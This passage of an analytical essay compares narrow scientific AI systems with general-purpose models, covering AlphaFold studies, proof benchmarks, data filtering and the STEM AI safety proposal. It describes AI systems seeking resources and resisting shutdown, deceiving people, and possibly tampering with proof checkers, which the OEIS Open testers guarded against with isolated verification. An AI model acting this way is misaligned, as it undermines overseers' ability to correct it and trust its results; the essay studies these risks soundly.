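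### Too little time, or too small a part

Richardson (2026), in *AI and science are colliding. How will they fuse?*, calls AlphaFold's effect on applied innovation "moderate and mixed". Richardson suggests that five years may be too short for applications to appear, or that AlphaFold may handle too little of the work between a protein and a product.

New drugs usually take 10 to 15 years to develop, which easily explains the lack of them. Time explains the missing rise in binding tests less well, because researchers can run these early on. Hill and Stein doubt another possible explanation, that biologists had already solved the structures of most proteins worth targeting. They cite an estimate that drugs could target as many as 4,500 proteins, of which approved drugs target only about 15%.

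They think it more likely that a structure alone is not enough to start looking for a drug. Researchers first have to establish what a protein does and whether it matters in a disease, which takes slow experiments in cells and animals. If they are right, both of Richardson's explanations are partly correct, because much of this work remains and it has only begun. Research linking proteins with previously unsolved structures to disease had already risen sharply by 2024. If time is the main obstacle, binding tests on those proteins should start to rise within a few years.

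The size of the part matters because of simple arithmetic. Suppose a step takes a share *p* of a project's time and a new tool makes that step *s* times as fast. If the steps happen one after another and nothing else changes, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, gives the factor by which a project speeds up when one step gets faster. If a tool makes the step instant, the factor is 1/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of the project's time that the step took. Removing a step that takes 10% of the time gives a factor of 1.11, so a 12-year project takes 10.8 years. Removing one that takes half the time gives a factor of 2, and the project takes six years. Improving the tool further soon makes little difference, since making the 10% step ten times as fast already gives a factor of 1.10.

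Hill goes further in Kellogg Insight's *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight?* (2026), arguing that drug discovery has so many bottlenecks that automating any single task would not meaningfully speed it up. That is plausible for structure prediction but too strong as a general rule. If clinical trials took up half of the total time, removing them would double the pace.

The formula also implies a limit on what systems without a model of minds can achieve on their own. If the steps that need such a model take a fifth of a project's time, making every other step instant would make the project at most five times faster. The AlphaFold studies do not measure this share, and it probably varies widely, from very little in pure mathematics to much more in a clinical trial. At present, the open-ended steps and the physical experiments probably limit narrow systems more.

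The formula can understate a tool's value. Kellogg Insight reports that the zebrafish lab lacked the expertise to solve the protein's structure and would have had to wait for someone else to do so. A tool can also make later steps more productive without speeding them up. For example, a lab that tests 20 candidates a year makes one discovery if 5% of them work, but four if a predictor picks better candidates and raises the rate to 20%.

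### More ideas than anyone can test

A tool that supplies more ideas without improving them adds to the backlog of untested ideas. If a lab can test 20 ideas a year and receives 100, its backlog grows by 80 a year. If AI increases the supply to 1,000, the lab still tests 20 and its backlog grows by 980.

There is some sign that this is happening. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK for a study from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, also titled *AI in Science*. On average, the scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. They also reported a larger backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial demand for ways to check AI output. These are the scientists' own impressions, and the backlog may have grown partly because they have more ideas worth testing.

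The study also examined 15 million conversations with Gemini and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised models. Scientists mostly used Gemini for general analysis, coding and preparing manuscripts, and the specialised models for field-specific predictions and data. Much of the work around narrow systems therefore already involves a general-purpose model. People still check the results. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) report in *Science at the Frontier* that academic scientists followed up on about a third of their research requests to ChatGPT by asking it to clarify, check or revise its answer.

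AI helps less with laboratory work than with other parts of research, as Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that physical testing will stay expensive without major investment in laboratories, even if generating a hypothesis comes to cost almost nothing. Hypotheses would then pile up waiting for laboratory tests.

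*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) considers what would happen if AI became better than people at nearly every scientific task that can be done on a computer. It predicts that progress would then depend on choosing what to pursue, getting physical evidence, validating results, and securing trust and institutional approval. Trust and approval involve other people, but gathering physical evidence would take time however well a system understood people. Mathematics could move much faster because both the search and the decisive checks can be done on a computer.

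### Whether AI tools narrow the questions

Narrow systems also influence the first step, choosing the question, because they make some questions much easier to answer. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a language model to find about 311,000 papers that applied AI among 41.3 million in the natural sciences. They represented each paper as a point in a space where similar papers lie close together, and measured how widely samples of papers were spread.

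Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not. But AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than other papers, and scientists engaged with each other's work 22% less in the research that followed them. Hao and colleagues found that AI papers cluster where data are abundant, and that a topic's popularity or funding priority explains almost none of the difference. The 4.63% difference is modest, and AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so the result doesn't show that science as a whole has narrowed.

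People also prefer familiar ideas. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, reports that 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. The scientists favoured ideas that resembled their own, and they cared more about whether an idea was likely to be true than whether it was new.

Studies of how AlphaFold has affected research in its field seem to disagree. In *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) examined 245,396 experimental structures. The share that concerned new kinds of protein had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year before AlphaFold 2. The decline then stopped, mainly among proteins that AlphaFold predicts with confidence. By late 2024 the share was 4.4 points higher than the old trend implied.

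Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, compared proteins according to how much of each one AlphaFold predicts confidently. For proteins it covers fully, they estimate that AlphaFold raised deposits of experimental structures by 41%. But the increase came from further work on proteins that biologists had already solved. First structures did not become more common, and the newly solved proteins tended to be close relatives of known ones.

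| Study | Comparison | Effect on experimental structures |
|---|---|---|
| Ampudia Vicente and Richardson | Scientists who build on AlphaFold and similar scientists who don't | 45 to 49% more, and more novel ones |
| Hill and Stein | Before and after the release | Total almost unchanged |
| Sun and colleagues | Trend before and after the release | The share of new kinds of protein stopped falling |
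| Mohnen and Gans | Proteins that AlphaFold predicts well and proteins it predicts badly | 41% more for fully covered proteins, but no rise in first structures |

These results are less contradictory than they seem. Scientists who adopt AlphaFold can deposit more structures while the total stays flat, if others deposit fewer or if the adopters were always going to be more productive. A decline can also stop without first structures becoming more common. Sun and colleagues count a protein as new if no earlier structure has a closely similar sequence, so a protein with more distant solved relatives can qualify. Mohnen and Gans instead measure the distance to the nearest solved relative and find that entirely new folds became rarer.

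Sun and colleagues propose that a tool's effect on which proteins researchers study depends on where it improves the odds of success most. Suppose a prediction raises the chance of success from 60 to 80% for a familiar protein and from 10 to 30% for a remote one. Success becomes a third more likely for the familiar protein but three times as likely for the remote one, so research should shift towards remote proteins. A tool that helps mainly with familiar proteins would have the opposite effect.

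Mohnen and Gans worry about the data future systems will learn from. A lab that solves a very unusual protein adds a great deal to the archive but receives little of the benefit, so labs will tend to do too little of this work unless funders pay for it. The US Protein Structure Initiative, which ran from 2000 to 2017, is a precedent. It deliberately chose proteins from large families with no known structure, but fewer than 3% of the proteins it selected ended up as structures in the archive.

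## General-purpose models and narrow systems on the same problems

General-purpose agents could take over some of the work people do around narrow systems, and might also replace the narrow systems. Two writers made opposite predictions about this well before language models could do research mathematics.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, expected AI to develop as a growing collection of services that each perform some kind of task. Some would develop new services, so the collection could eventually do anything that a superintelligent agent could do. Drexler saw agents as one product among many and not as a "natural or necessary engine of progress". He thought developers would do best to get broad abilities by combining focused ones.

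The essayist Gwern Branwen had argued the opposite in 2016, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI only calculates and leaves the acting to people, while an agent AI acts by itself. Branwen expected tools to be less intelligent, efficient and valuable than agents, reasoning that all problems are reinforcement-learning problems. Branwen argued that even a system that only answers questions has to choose what to calculate next, and that one that learns to choose well is already partly an agent.

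Neither prediction is quite about models of minds. Drexler's services could know a great deal about the world, and he wanted to guide them with strong models of human approval, which Kumar and Garrabrant would count as human models. An agent can also be narrow, as AlphaProof is. So when a general-purpose agent beats a narrow system, the reason may be the agent's breadth, its freedom to act, or both.

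### Nine Erdős problems

Mathematics allows the fairest comparison, because the same checker can check the results of both kinds of system. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran AlphaProof Nexus, which combines Gemini agents with AlphaProof, on 353 open problems from a catalogue of questions posed by Paul Erdős and his collaborators. It solved nine for a few hundred dollars each, including two that had been open for 56 years. It also proved 44 of 492 open conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS).

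To find out which parts of the system mattered, the team tested simpler versions on the nine solved problems. The simplest version is a loop in which Gemini 3.1 Pro receives a Lean file with a gap where the proof should go, reasons about the problem and edits the file. Lean returns any errors, and Gemini revises the file. If a session ends with gaps left, Gemini adds a note on the lessons from that session, and the next session starts from there. The full system can also call AlphaProof to fill a gap, and it keeps a shared pool of drafts that other agents rank.

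| What searched for the proof | Solved, out of the nine |
|---|---|
| Full system | 9 |
| Simple loop with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 |
| Simple loop with smaller Gemini models | 0 |
| AlphaProof alone | 0 |

The full system was two to five times cheaper than the simple loop on two of the hardest problems, but roughly twice as expensive on the others for which Tsoukalas and colleagues compare costs in detail.

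The test favours the full system because the nine problems are the ones it had already solved. Nobody knows whether the simple loop would have solved some of the other 344. The test was also slightly unfair to AlphaProof, which ran only its tree search, without the training on variants of a single problem that had greatly improved its olympiad results. Still, AlphaProof, a narrow prover that came close to a silver medallist's standard in 2024, solved none of these problems, which a general-purpose model could solve using Lean's error messages.

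Newer models widened the gap. *OEIS Open*, from the research group Epoch AI, tested general-purpose models on the same 492 conjectures, giving them a few basic tools and a limit of $50 per conjecture. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 (30%), GPT-5.5 settled 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash settled 22%. Each settled conjecture cost between $6 and $10 on average, about the same as for AlphaProof Nexus. Claude Opus 4.8 came out only three months after the Gemini model used in AlphaProof Nexus. Neither a library of 476,000 mathematics papers nor a more elaborate agent design improved the results.

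One of the conjectures concerns the numbers 2*ᵏ* − *k*. For each *n*, *m* is the smallest number such that the first *m* of these numbers leave every possible remainder when divided by *n*. The mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun conjectured in 2013 that *m* is always less than 2(*pₙ* − 1), where *pₙ* is the *n*th prime. The conjecture fails at *n* = 550,172, where *m* is at least 17,135,927 and Sun's limit is at most 17,135,926. The model had to find this case and prove in Lean that the calculation was right.

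Most of the conjectures have probably received little attention, and Sun alone proposed 37% of them. People reviewed the formal statements behind AlphaProof Nexus's 44 proofs, but nobody has done the same for the 147. Faulty statements are still unlikely to explain a threefold difference on the same list. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) also point out in *From Solvers to Research* that a checked proof doesn't show that a result is new.

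### Simple loops and trained provers

A team at Meta looked more closely at how much special design a general-purpose model needs. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop like DeepMind's simplest version, but with better tools for searching Lean's library and testing fragments of a proof. The team ran it with the same Gemini model on five of the nine Erdős problems. A single attempt succeeded 82.5% of the time, at an average of $121 per success, compared with 76% and $317 for the full AlphaProof Nexus. On a sixth problem, Erdős 125, all sixteen of h1's attempts failed because Lean ran out of time, while the full AlphaProof Nexus solved it.

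With a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, h1 also settled eight of 236 problems listed as open. It found errors in several formal statements. For example, it disproved a formal version of the Poincaré conjecture, a theorem about three-dimensional shapes, because the statement left out a condition.

Most of these comparisons are between a simple loop and a more elaborate workflow around the same general-purpose model, so they provide little evidence about narrow networks. The comparison with AlphaProof is more relevant. AlphaProof proved 50 of 100 formalised research conjectures with known solutions. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive open model, matched that in h1 at an estimated limit of $0.30 per problem and proved 64 at about $5. GPT-5.6 Sol proved 78.

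*Eureka* makes a similar comparison on PutnamBench, a set of 672 problems from the Putnam competition. Eureka is a public proving service that runs DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open general-purpose model, without further training.

| System | Model | Share solved | Reported cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | Trained to write Lean proofs | 12.8% | Not given |
| LongCat-Flash-Prover | Trained to write Lean proofs | 41.5% | Not given |
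| Seed-Prover 1.5 | Trained to write Lean proofs | 86.5% | About $300, by an outside estimate |
| Leanstral 1.5 | Trained to write Lean proofs | 87.5% | $4 |
| Eureka | General-purpose | 99.7% | $0.17 |
| h1 with GPT-5.5, repeated attempts | General-purpose | 100% | $17.86 |

The systems had different numbers of attempts, their costs were calculated differently, and the general-purpose models are mostly newer. Those models may also have been trained on published solutions to old Putnam problems. That exposure can't fully explain their results, though, because GPT-5.2 solved all twelve problems from the 2025 competition in h1, and Moalla and colleagues chose that model because it was released before the problems or their solutions were published.

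The trained provers in this table also began as language models trained on general text, so their lower scores are not evidence of what a prover loses by not knowing about people. Specialised training in Lean stopped being much of an advantage once general-purpose models could write Lean well, read its error messages and keep revising for hours.

General-purpose models learn some unhelpful habits from human text. Moalla and colleagues got poor results when they used one-line prompts on open Erdős problems, and a single attempt with detailed prompts did better than six with the short ones. The detailed prompts included an instruction not to give up merely because a problem is open. A model can presumably learn to give up on open problems from what people write about them. AlphaProof's training did not teach it to treat famous theorems differently.

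Workflow design still seems to matter when no program can check the work. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes agents that Liu helped build for proofs in ordinary English. One of them, Rethlas, uses one agent to write a proof and another to look for errors. On a problem about algebraic groups, GPT-5.5 Pro alone gave a wrong proof, while Rethlas, using GPT-5.5, found a correct one in 44 minutes. In all eleven OpenAI preprints it examined, a separate checking agent found mistakes that OpenAI's own model had missed. These are selected cases from a developer of the tools, but they fit the other results. A simple loop does well with Lean because Lean catches every bad step, but a workflow for proofs in ordinary English has to include its own checker.

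### Two theorems of 2026

The most important results of 2026 also came from general-purpose models. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly 1 apart. On a square grid with spacing 1, most points have four neighbours at distance 1, which gives about 2*n* pairs, since each pair involves two points.

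A finer grid, with neighbouring points 1/√65 apart, gives more pairs. Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², two points are at distance 1 if they are 1 step apart in one direction and 8 in the other, or 4 and 7. Each point therefore has 16 others at distance 1, which makes about 8*n* pairs, ignoring the edges. In 1946 Erdős used this idea to get *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) pairs for some constant *C*. The exponent falls towards 1 as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep it a fixed amount above 1.

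OpenAI's model found arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, for a fixed δ > 0. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. The extra factor, *n*^0.014, doesn't reach 2 until *n* is about 3 × 10²¹, but it eventually exceeds the factor from Erdős's grids. The proof replaces the whole numbers behind the grid with more elaborate number systems from algebraic number theory, which have more symmetries and therefore more differences of length 1. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper.

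OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model with no special training for mathematics and no scaffolding to search for proofs. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* also describes it as a language model trained for general reasoning. Its breadth probably helped, because the solution connects two distant parts of mathematics. AlphaGeometry's language can't express the problem.

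Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude Fable 5, another general-purpose model, to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, and announced it in July. The conjecture concerns maps that move each point of a space to a new position given by polynomials. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volume near each point. If the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map never flattens or folds any small region. The conjecture is that such a map never sends two different points to the same place. According to Liu, the counterexample is a map of degree 7 in three dimensions that meets this condition but sends different points to the same place. The two-dimensional case, which experts care about most, is still open.

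A narrow search could score candidate maps automatically, because each is easy to check by calculation, but it would need very good guidance. A map of this kind has up to 360 coefficients, and even if each could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10¹⁷² maps to try. A specialised network might have learned to provide that guidance, but nobody reported one that did.

Later results on Liu's list also came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude in November. These models were trained on an enormous amount of text about people, but none of the theorems is about people, and a proof checker would accept the same arguments from a system trained without such text.

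### Where specialised systems still have an advantage

A language model has much less of an advantage in predicting physical measurements. Biology articles describe what a protein does, but they rarely give the position of every atom, and the evidence about which residues touch is spread across billions of sequences. AlphaFold and Biohub's ESMC learned directly from those sequences. Reading about proteins is evidently a poor substitute, since the coding agents that Zheng tested did much worse without databases.

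GraphCast, DeepMind's weather forecasting network, learned from about four decades of reconstructed weather data. It describes the atmosphere at about a million points around the globe with roughly 235 million numbers, and predicts all of those numbers six hours ahead. A single state of the atmosphere written out as text would be far too long for a language model to take in at once.

Designers can also build facts about space into a specialised network, as with AlphaFold 2's triangle updates and GNoME's links between nearby atoms. Such a network starts with some of the geometry that a language model would have to learn from examples. This matters most when examples are scarce, as they are for protein structures and measured properties of crystals.

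Cost is another reason to keep narrow systems. Even at Eureka's price of $0.17 per problem, assessing each of GNoME's billion-plus candidate crystals with a general-purpose model would cost over $170 million. A small network can discard most of them for almost nothing.

These advantages might not last. AlphaGeometry's small language model was once much better than GPT-4 at suggesting auxiliary points, and in 2024 DeepMind needed two specialised provers to reach a silver-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Two years later, h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six problems of that year's contest, for about $8 each.

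Mathematics was unusually easy for general-purpose models to take over because so much of it exists as text and Lean can catch mistakes in formal proofs within seconds. A prediction of how a new drug binds may take months to test by experiment. More capable agents may also not need to replace narrow predictors, since they can run them as tools. Di Gianluca and colleagues already took roughly this approach to crystals, using both Claude and a small network that predicts disorder.

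### Which part made the discovery

When a general-purpose agent uses a narrow system as a tool, it can be hard to tell which was responsible for the result. Erdős 125 is a good case because Tsoukalas and colleagues published an example of how AlphaProof Nexus worked on it and also tested the system's parts separately.

Let *A* be the set of whole numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, such as 0, 1, 3, 4 and 9. Let *B* be the set of whole numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1, such as 0, 1, 4, 5 and 16. The problem is to determine whether the sums of a number from *A* and a number from *B* make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to *N* for every large enough *N*.

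Up to *N*, the set *A* has roughly *N*^0.63 members and *B* has roughly *N*^0.5, which makes about *N*^1.13 pairs. That is more than enough to cover every number if the sums are spread evenly, but counting the pairs doesn't show whether they are, so it doesn't settle the question.

But the sums leave gaps where a power of 3 is close to a power of 4, as 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256 are. The largest member of *A* below 243 is 121, and the largest member of *B* below 256 is 85. Adding members no larger than these gives at most 206, and any other sum is at least 243, so no number from 207 to 242 is a sum. One such gap removes only about a sixth of the numbers up to that point, but the proof combines gaps at many scales to show that the share of numbers that are sums keeps dropping arbitrarily close to zero.

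In the published example, Gemini reached the answer "no" after five minutes of reasoning. It wrote an outline and sent the unproved parts to AlphaProof, which proved the simpler bounds in about ten minutes but failed on the main claim. Gemini assessed this claim as too big to prove in one piece and proposed first finding powers of 3 and 4 that nearly match, then bounding the gaps there. After several more edits, AlphaProof proved the remaining pieces in under three minutes.

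The main idea therefore came from Gemini, and AlphaProof proved the pieces. Separate tests support this, since AlphaProof alone solved none of the nine problems, while the simple loop solved this one without AlphaProof, at greater cost. The surrounding software also mattered, since h1 used the same Gemini model and failed on this problem sixteen times.

In another project, the narrow tool may have contributed more. Ju, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* that Rethlas, an agent running on GPT-5.4, solved a problem in commutative algebra that D. D. Anderson had posed in 2014. Rethlas used Matlas, a search engine that represents about 13.6 million mathematical statements as points in a space and returns those closest to a query. Matlas found a crucial technical result by the mathematician Jensen. A second agent then turned the argument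 into a Lean proof and filled gaps in it.

Jensen deserves some of the credit here for proving the result, as does the agent that worked out how to use it. Ju and colleagues do not report whether Rethlas could have solved the problem without Matlas. In *OEIS Open*, access to a large library of papers made no difference, perhaps because its conjectures depend less on distant results. A search tool probably matters most when a problem needs a particular theorem that few people would think to look for.

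A general-purpose agent that calls a narrow tool is useful, but it loses the narrow system's main safety advantage, because the agent may be able to write files, run programs and reason about the people who will read its output. The agents in *OEIS Open* could run arbitrary commands and might have tampered with Lean's library or with the statement they were supposed to prove. *OEIS Open* therefore compiled each proof in a second environment, isolated from the agent's, and checked it in a third. None of the three had network access.

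Branwen's prediction has held up better in mathematics, where agents that act, read the response and try again have overtaken provers that follow a fixed routine. Drexler was right that specialised services would remain useful, but general-purpose agents now often use them.

### Skills that arrive together

Leading general-purpose models also show some situational awareness and can deceive people, at least in tests that give them a reason to. So the systems that now do the best mathematics also have several of the abilities that strategic deception needs. This does not show that mathematics at this level requires those abilities.

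Pretraining on human text can give a model both mathematical and social skills without either depending on the other. The text contains proofs, but also lies, misunderstandings, and discussions of how companies test AI. Developers then train the same model to work towards goals over long periods, which helps with proofs and could help with deception. Children with bigger feet read better because they tend to be older and have had more practice, and a shared cause could link these skills too. If every leading model has had this kind of training, we would expect the skills to appear together whether or not science needs both.

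The Erdős tests give some evidence that knowing about people was not the deciding factor. The smaller Gemini models had also learned from broad human text, but they solved none of the nine problems in the same loop that worked for the larger model.

AlphaProof's failure is equally hard to attribute to a lack of training on text about people. Its network is small and proposes single tactics, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro can plan a whole proof in words and write its own lemmas. AlphaProof is also older and was trained on much less mathematical text. Any of these differences could explain the result. A fair test would compare two models with the same size and mathematical training that differ only in how much text about people they were trained on. The experiment with AlphaGeometry2 comes closest, but it covered only plane geometry and compared training on mathematical text with no such training.

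Some knowledge of people probably helps a general-purpose model do mathematics, as it does when a model translates problems into Lean. It mostly helps the model understand what other mathematicians mean, because once the statement is fixed, the proof doesn't depend on what anyone believes.

The skills could also develop together without shared training data if general reasoning already builds the components that Sahin and colleagues found behind false-belief tests. A model trained without text about people might then need only a little contact with people to start modelling their beliefs. Even if developers removed every story about deception from the training data, the model could still quickly learn to deceive.

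## Whether a general scientific reasoner can be trained without data about people

The leading models learned mathematics and social skills from the same text, so their abilities can't show whether a general scientific reasoner needs both. A more direct test would be to train one without data about people. Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI, assessed such a plan, called STEM AI, in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020).

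### STEM AI

Under this plan, developers train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They also use transparency tools, which examine a network's internal workings, to confirm that the model's reasoning stays within those problems. The model would be far broader than AlphaFold, but its training would include little about people, making it much less able to trick them.

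Hubinger assesses every proposal on four questions. One is outer alignment, which is whether people would like a model that fully optimised its training objective. STEM AI probably fails this test, because the best possible solver of scientific problems would benefit from having more computers and energy, and from not being switched off, whatever problem it was working on. Pursuing these things would bring it into conflict with people.

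Inner alignment is the problem of getting training to produce the model that the developers intended. Even if confining a model to science keeps it far from the worst failures of this kind, as hoped, the model could build others that are not confined. Suppose someone asks a STEM AI for a program that forecasts a series of numbers, which happen to be electricity sales. The AI can design a good learning algorithm without modelling people, but once the algorithm runs on real data, it may learn to model customers because that gives the best forecasts.

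Hubinger sees two possible remedies. Developers could try to prevent the model from searching internally for ways to achieve an objective. Or they could allow only a myopic search, which scores each output by a fixed standard regardless of its consequences. Either might be easier in a model that has no information about people, because modelling an agent makes a system more likely to become one.

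A method is training-competitive if a leading developer could use it without losing its lead. In 2020, Hubinger left open whether this approach qualifies, since that depends on how hard scientific problems are for machine learning compared with language. In mathematics, at least, the evidence since then has favoured models that start from language.

Performance competitiveness means that the finished system would do what people want from advanced AI. A STEM AI could not do most jobs, but Hubinger thinks that cures for major diseases or advances in nanotechnology could easily be worth more than anything another kind of AI would offer.

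### Shah's bet

In their 2021 conversation, Garrabrant told Shah he wanted to know whether AI could do superhuman scientific work without learning from people. Shah thought it almost certainly could do some such work, and gave AlphaFold as proof. Garrabrant meant something broader, a single system that could solve physics problems in general, and Shah said he would probably bet against that.

He said the evolution-like search this would require would be long as well as risky. Each piece of good decision-making that designers supply shortens the search, and human examples supply many pieces at once.

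Garrabrant replied that designers could supply some of those pieces, using theories of how an ideal reasoner would decide. He doubted that people's actual habits were much more useful than such theories. He also suggested training methods like those used for Go programs, which improve by playing against themselves. A system might practise on mathematical questions or in simulated worlds, and engineers might then restate a problem such as building a quantum computer as mathematics.

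A member of the audience pointed out that such methods suit problems a computer with unlimited time could solve by trying everything. These include Go and formal proof, where a program can check each attempt. To predict the behaviour of a new drug this way, someone would first need an accurate simulator of the body.

Shah thought a plan based on human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to work. He was comparing whole plans for safe AI, not estimating whether a scientific reasoner could learn without people. He may be right that learning from people is much easier, though AlphaGeometry2 showed that learning without them can work in plane geometry.

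### Practice on brackets and fictional facts

Some researchers have tried to teach reasoning with data that nobody wrote. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) first trained networks on sequences produced by simple programs. One program generates balanced brackets, such as ( [ ] ) but not ( [ ) ], so a network has to track which brackets are still open to predict the next symbol. Other programs sort numbers, reverse lists or keep track of a stack of items.

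Training on bracket sequences also helped with other tasks. In one, a small network gets 30 labelled values and has to return the one that matches a given label. Training on brackets first raised its accuracy from 10% to 98%. Shuffling the bracket sequences removed the benefit, so the network must have learned something from their structure.

Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues then gave larger networks, with up to 1.3 billion parameters, a warm-up that made up only 0.1 to 0.3% of their training data. To reach the usual accuracy, the networks needed 55% of the usual data for English text, 67% for computer code and 86% for a set of mathematical exercises. The saving may be smallest for the exercises because a program generated them, as with the warm-up data.

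So models can learn some reasoning skills more efficiently from abstract data than from human text. But nearly all of the training came after the warm-up, and it used English and code written by people.

*Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026) tests a later stage of training. Language models practised on questions, generated from templates, that required them to combine several fictional facts. They then did better on real questions of this kind. None of the fictional facts appeared in the real questions, so the models can't have memorised the answers during practice. However, they had already been pretrained, so the practice may have brought out a skill they had learned from human text.

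*Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) tests the warm-up on abstract tasks in chemistry, where labelled measurements are scarce. Here too, the abstract tasks supplement training on data from the field, in this case molecules. The paper also reviews work in which networks learned useful visual skills from fractals. None of these experiments produced a general reasoner from abstract data alone, so they do not yet refute Shah's prediction.

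### Filtering a subject out

Developers could instead start with human text and remove the parts they don't want. Three recent experiments removed text about scientific subjects that someone might misuse, or about harmless stand-ins for those subjects.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents containing two or more items from a list of terms related to biological weapons. This removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. In a variant for the last stage, a small network checked the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. This used less than 1% of the total computing.

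In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical words and phrases from training data, which let them keep the rest of a mostly harmless document. A small classifier used context to identify what to remove, since "virus" can be a term in medicine or in computer security. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the model matched an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 of the computation.

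In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn only from protein sequences.

| | O'Brien and colleagues | Rathi and Radford | Maiwald and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model | Language model, 6.9 billion parameters | Language model, 1.8 billion | Protein model, 3 billion |
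| Subject removed | Biology related to weapons | Medicine | Viral proteins |
| Effect on that subject | Much less knowledge | About chance level on two medical exams | Worse predictions, mainly for retroviruses |
| Effect on other subjects | None observed | Slightly worse at biology, no change in other sciences | Almost none |
| Retraining needed to restore the ability | Up to 300 million tokens, about $50 of computing | 13 times as much text as after a leading method of erasing knowledge | $47 to $79 of computing |

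Filtering a narrow subject out of the training data therefore does little harm to a model's other abilities. Filtering also becomes more effective as models grow, which is encouraging for STEM AI because a general scientific reasoner would presumably be large.

The protein experiment also gives reason for caution, because models trained without viral proteins still got better at predicting the effects of viral mutations as they grew. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation between their predictions and measurements rose by 0.071, which is 36% of the 0.196 rise for models trained on everything. The filtered models presumably improved because viral proteins obey the same chemistry as other proteins. A STEM AI might likewise get better at predicting people as it grows if part of that skill is general reasoning, though nobody has measured how large that part is.

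Restoring the missing ability also takes little computing. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, retraining the largest protein model took less than half of 1% of the computing used in its original training. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good data may be harder to get than computing, since the set of documents and test questions they relied on cost over $200,000 to make. That difficulty offers some protection against a person who wants to learn about weapons, but much less for a developer who wants to keep a system from learning about people, because text about people is easy to get.

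A system trained without data about people may not need retraining to learn about them. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered questions about the biology filtered out of their training data well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A STEM AI that could learn a new branch of physics from its input could presumably learn some psychology the same way, and every user request would contain some information about the user.

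Filtering the training data may help a little by making unfamiliar subjects easy for a model to recognise. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions. The model that had never seen medical words refused new medical questions twice as often as an ordinary model did, without refusing ordinary requests more often. Similar training might teach a STEM AI to stop when a problem turns to people.

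### Why people are harder to filter out than viruses

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents. It has worked less well against propensities, such as a tendency to write abuse, which require no precise knowledge. Understanding minds is an ability rather than a propensity, but it is similarly hard to filter out because a model can learn it from almost any text in which someone wants, expects or misunderstands something.

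Removing all such text would leave a very different collection from the ones in these experiments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists high costs, filtering errors and damage to data quality as obstacles even to removing only harmful material. Small amounts of text that the filters miss can also matter. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

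Scientific text also contains information about people. When a mathematician writes "clearly", the word reflects what the writer expects readers to know more than it describes the theorem, so a rough idea of those readers would help a model predict where the word will appear. Programmers choose names that colleagues will understand, and write tests for mistakes they expect colleagues to make. In cryptography, the definition of a secure system depends on what an attacker knows and wants, so a filter could not remove that information without removing the subject.

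In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant argue that even an abstract puzzle contains information about its designer, and more so if the designer chose it to prepare the system for problems people care about. In Sudoku, for example, suppose four empty cells form a rectangle that spans two rows, two columns and two boxes. Three of them can only be 1 or 2, and the fourth can be 1, 2 or 5. If the fourth were 1 or 2, swapping the 1s and 2s would give a second solution. Published puzzles have only one solution, so the fourth cell must be 5. This step relies on what the setter intended as well as the rules of the grid.

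A solver can learn the trick as a statistical regularity without representing a setter. It can probably learn most such traces this way, as the A-Lab's recipe models did when they reproduced chemists' habits. But a good scientific reasoner is supposed to look for simple explanations that cover many observations, so a much more capable system might explain thousands of separate regularities by the single hypothesis that creatures with limited knowledge and particular aims produced the data.

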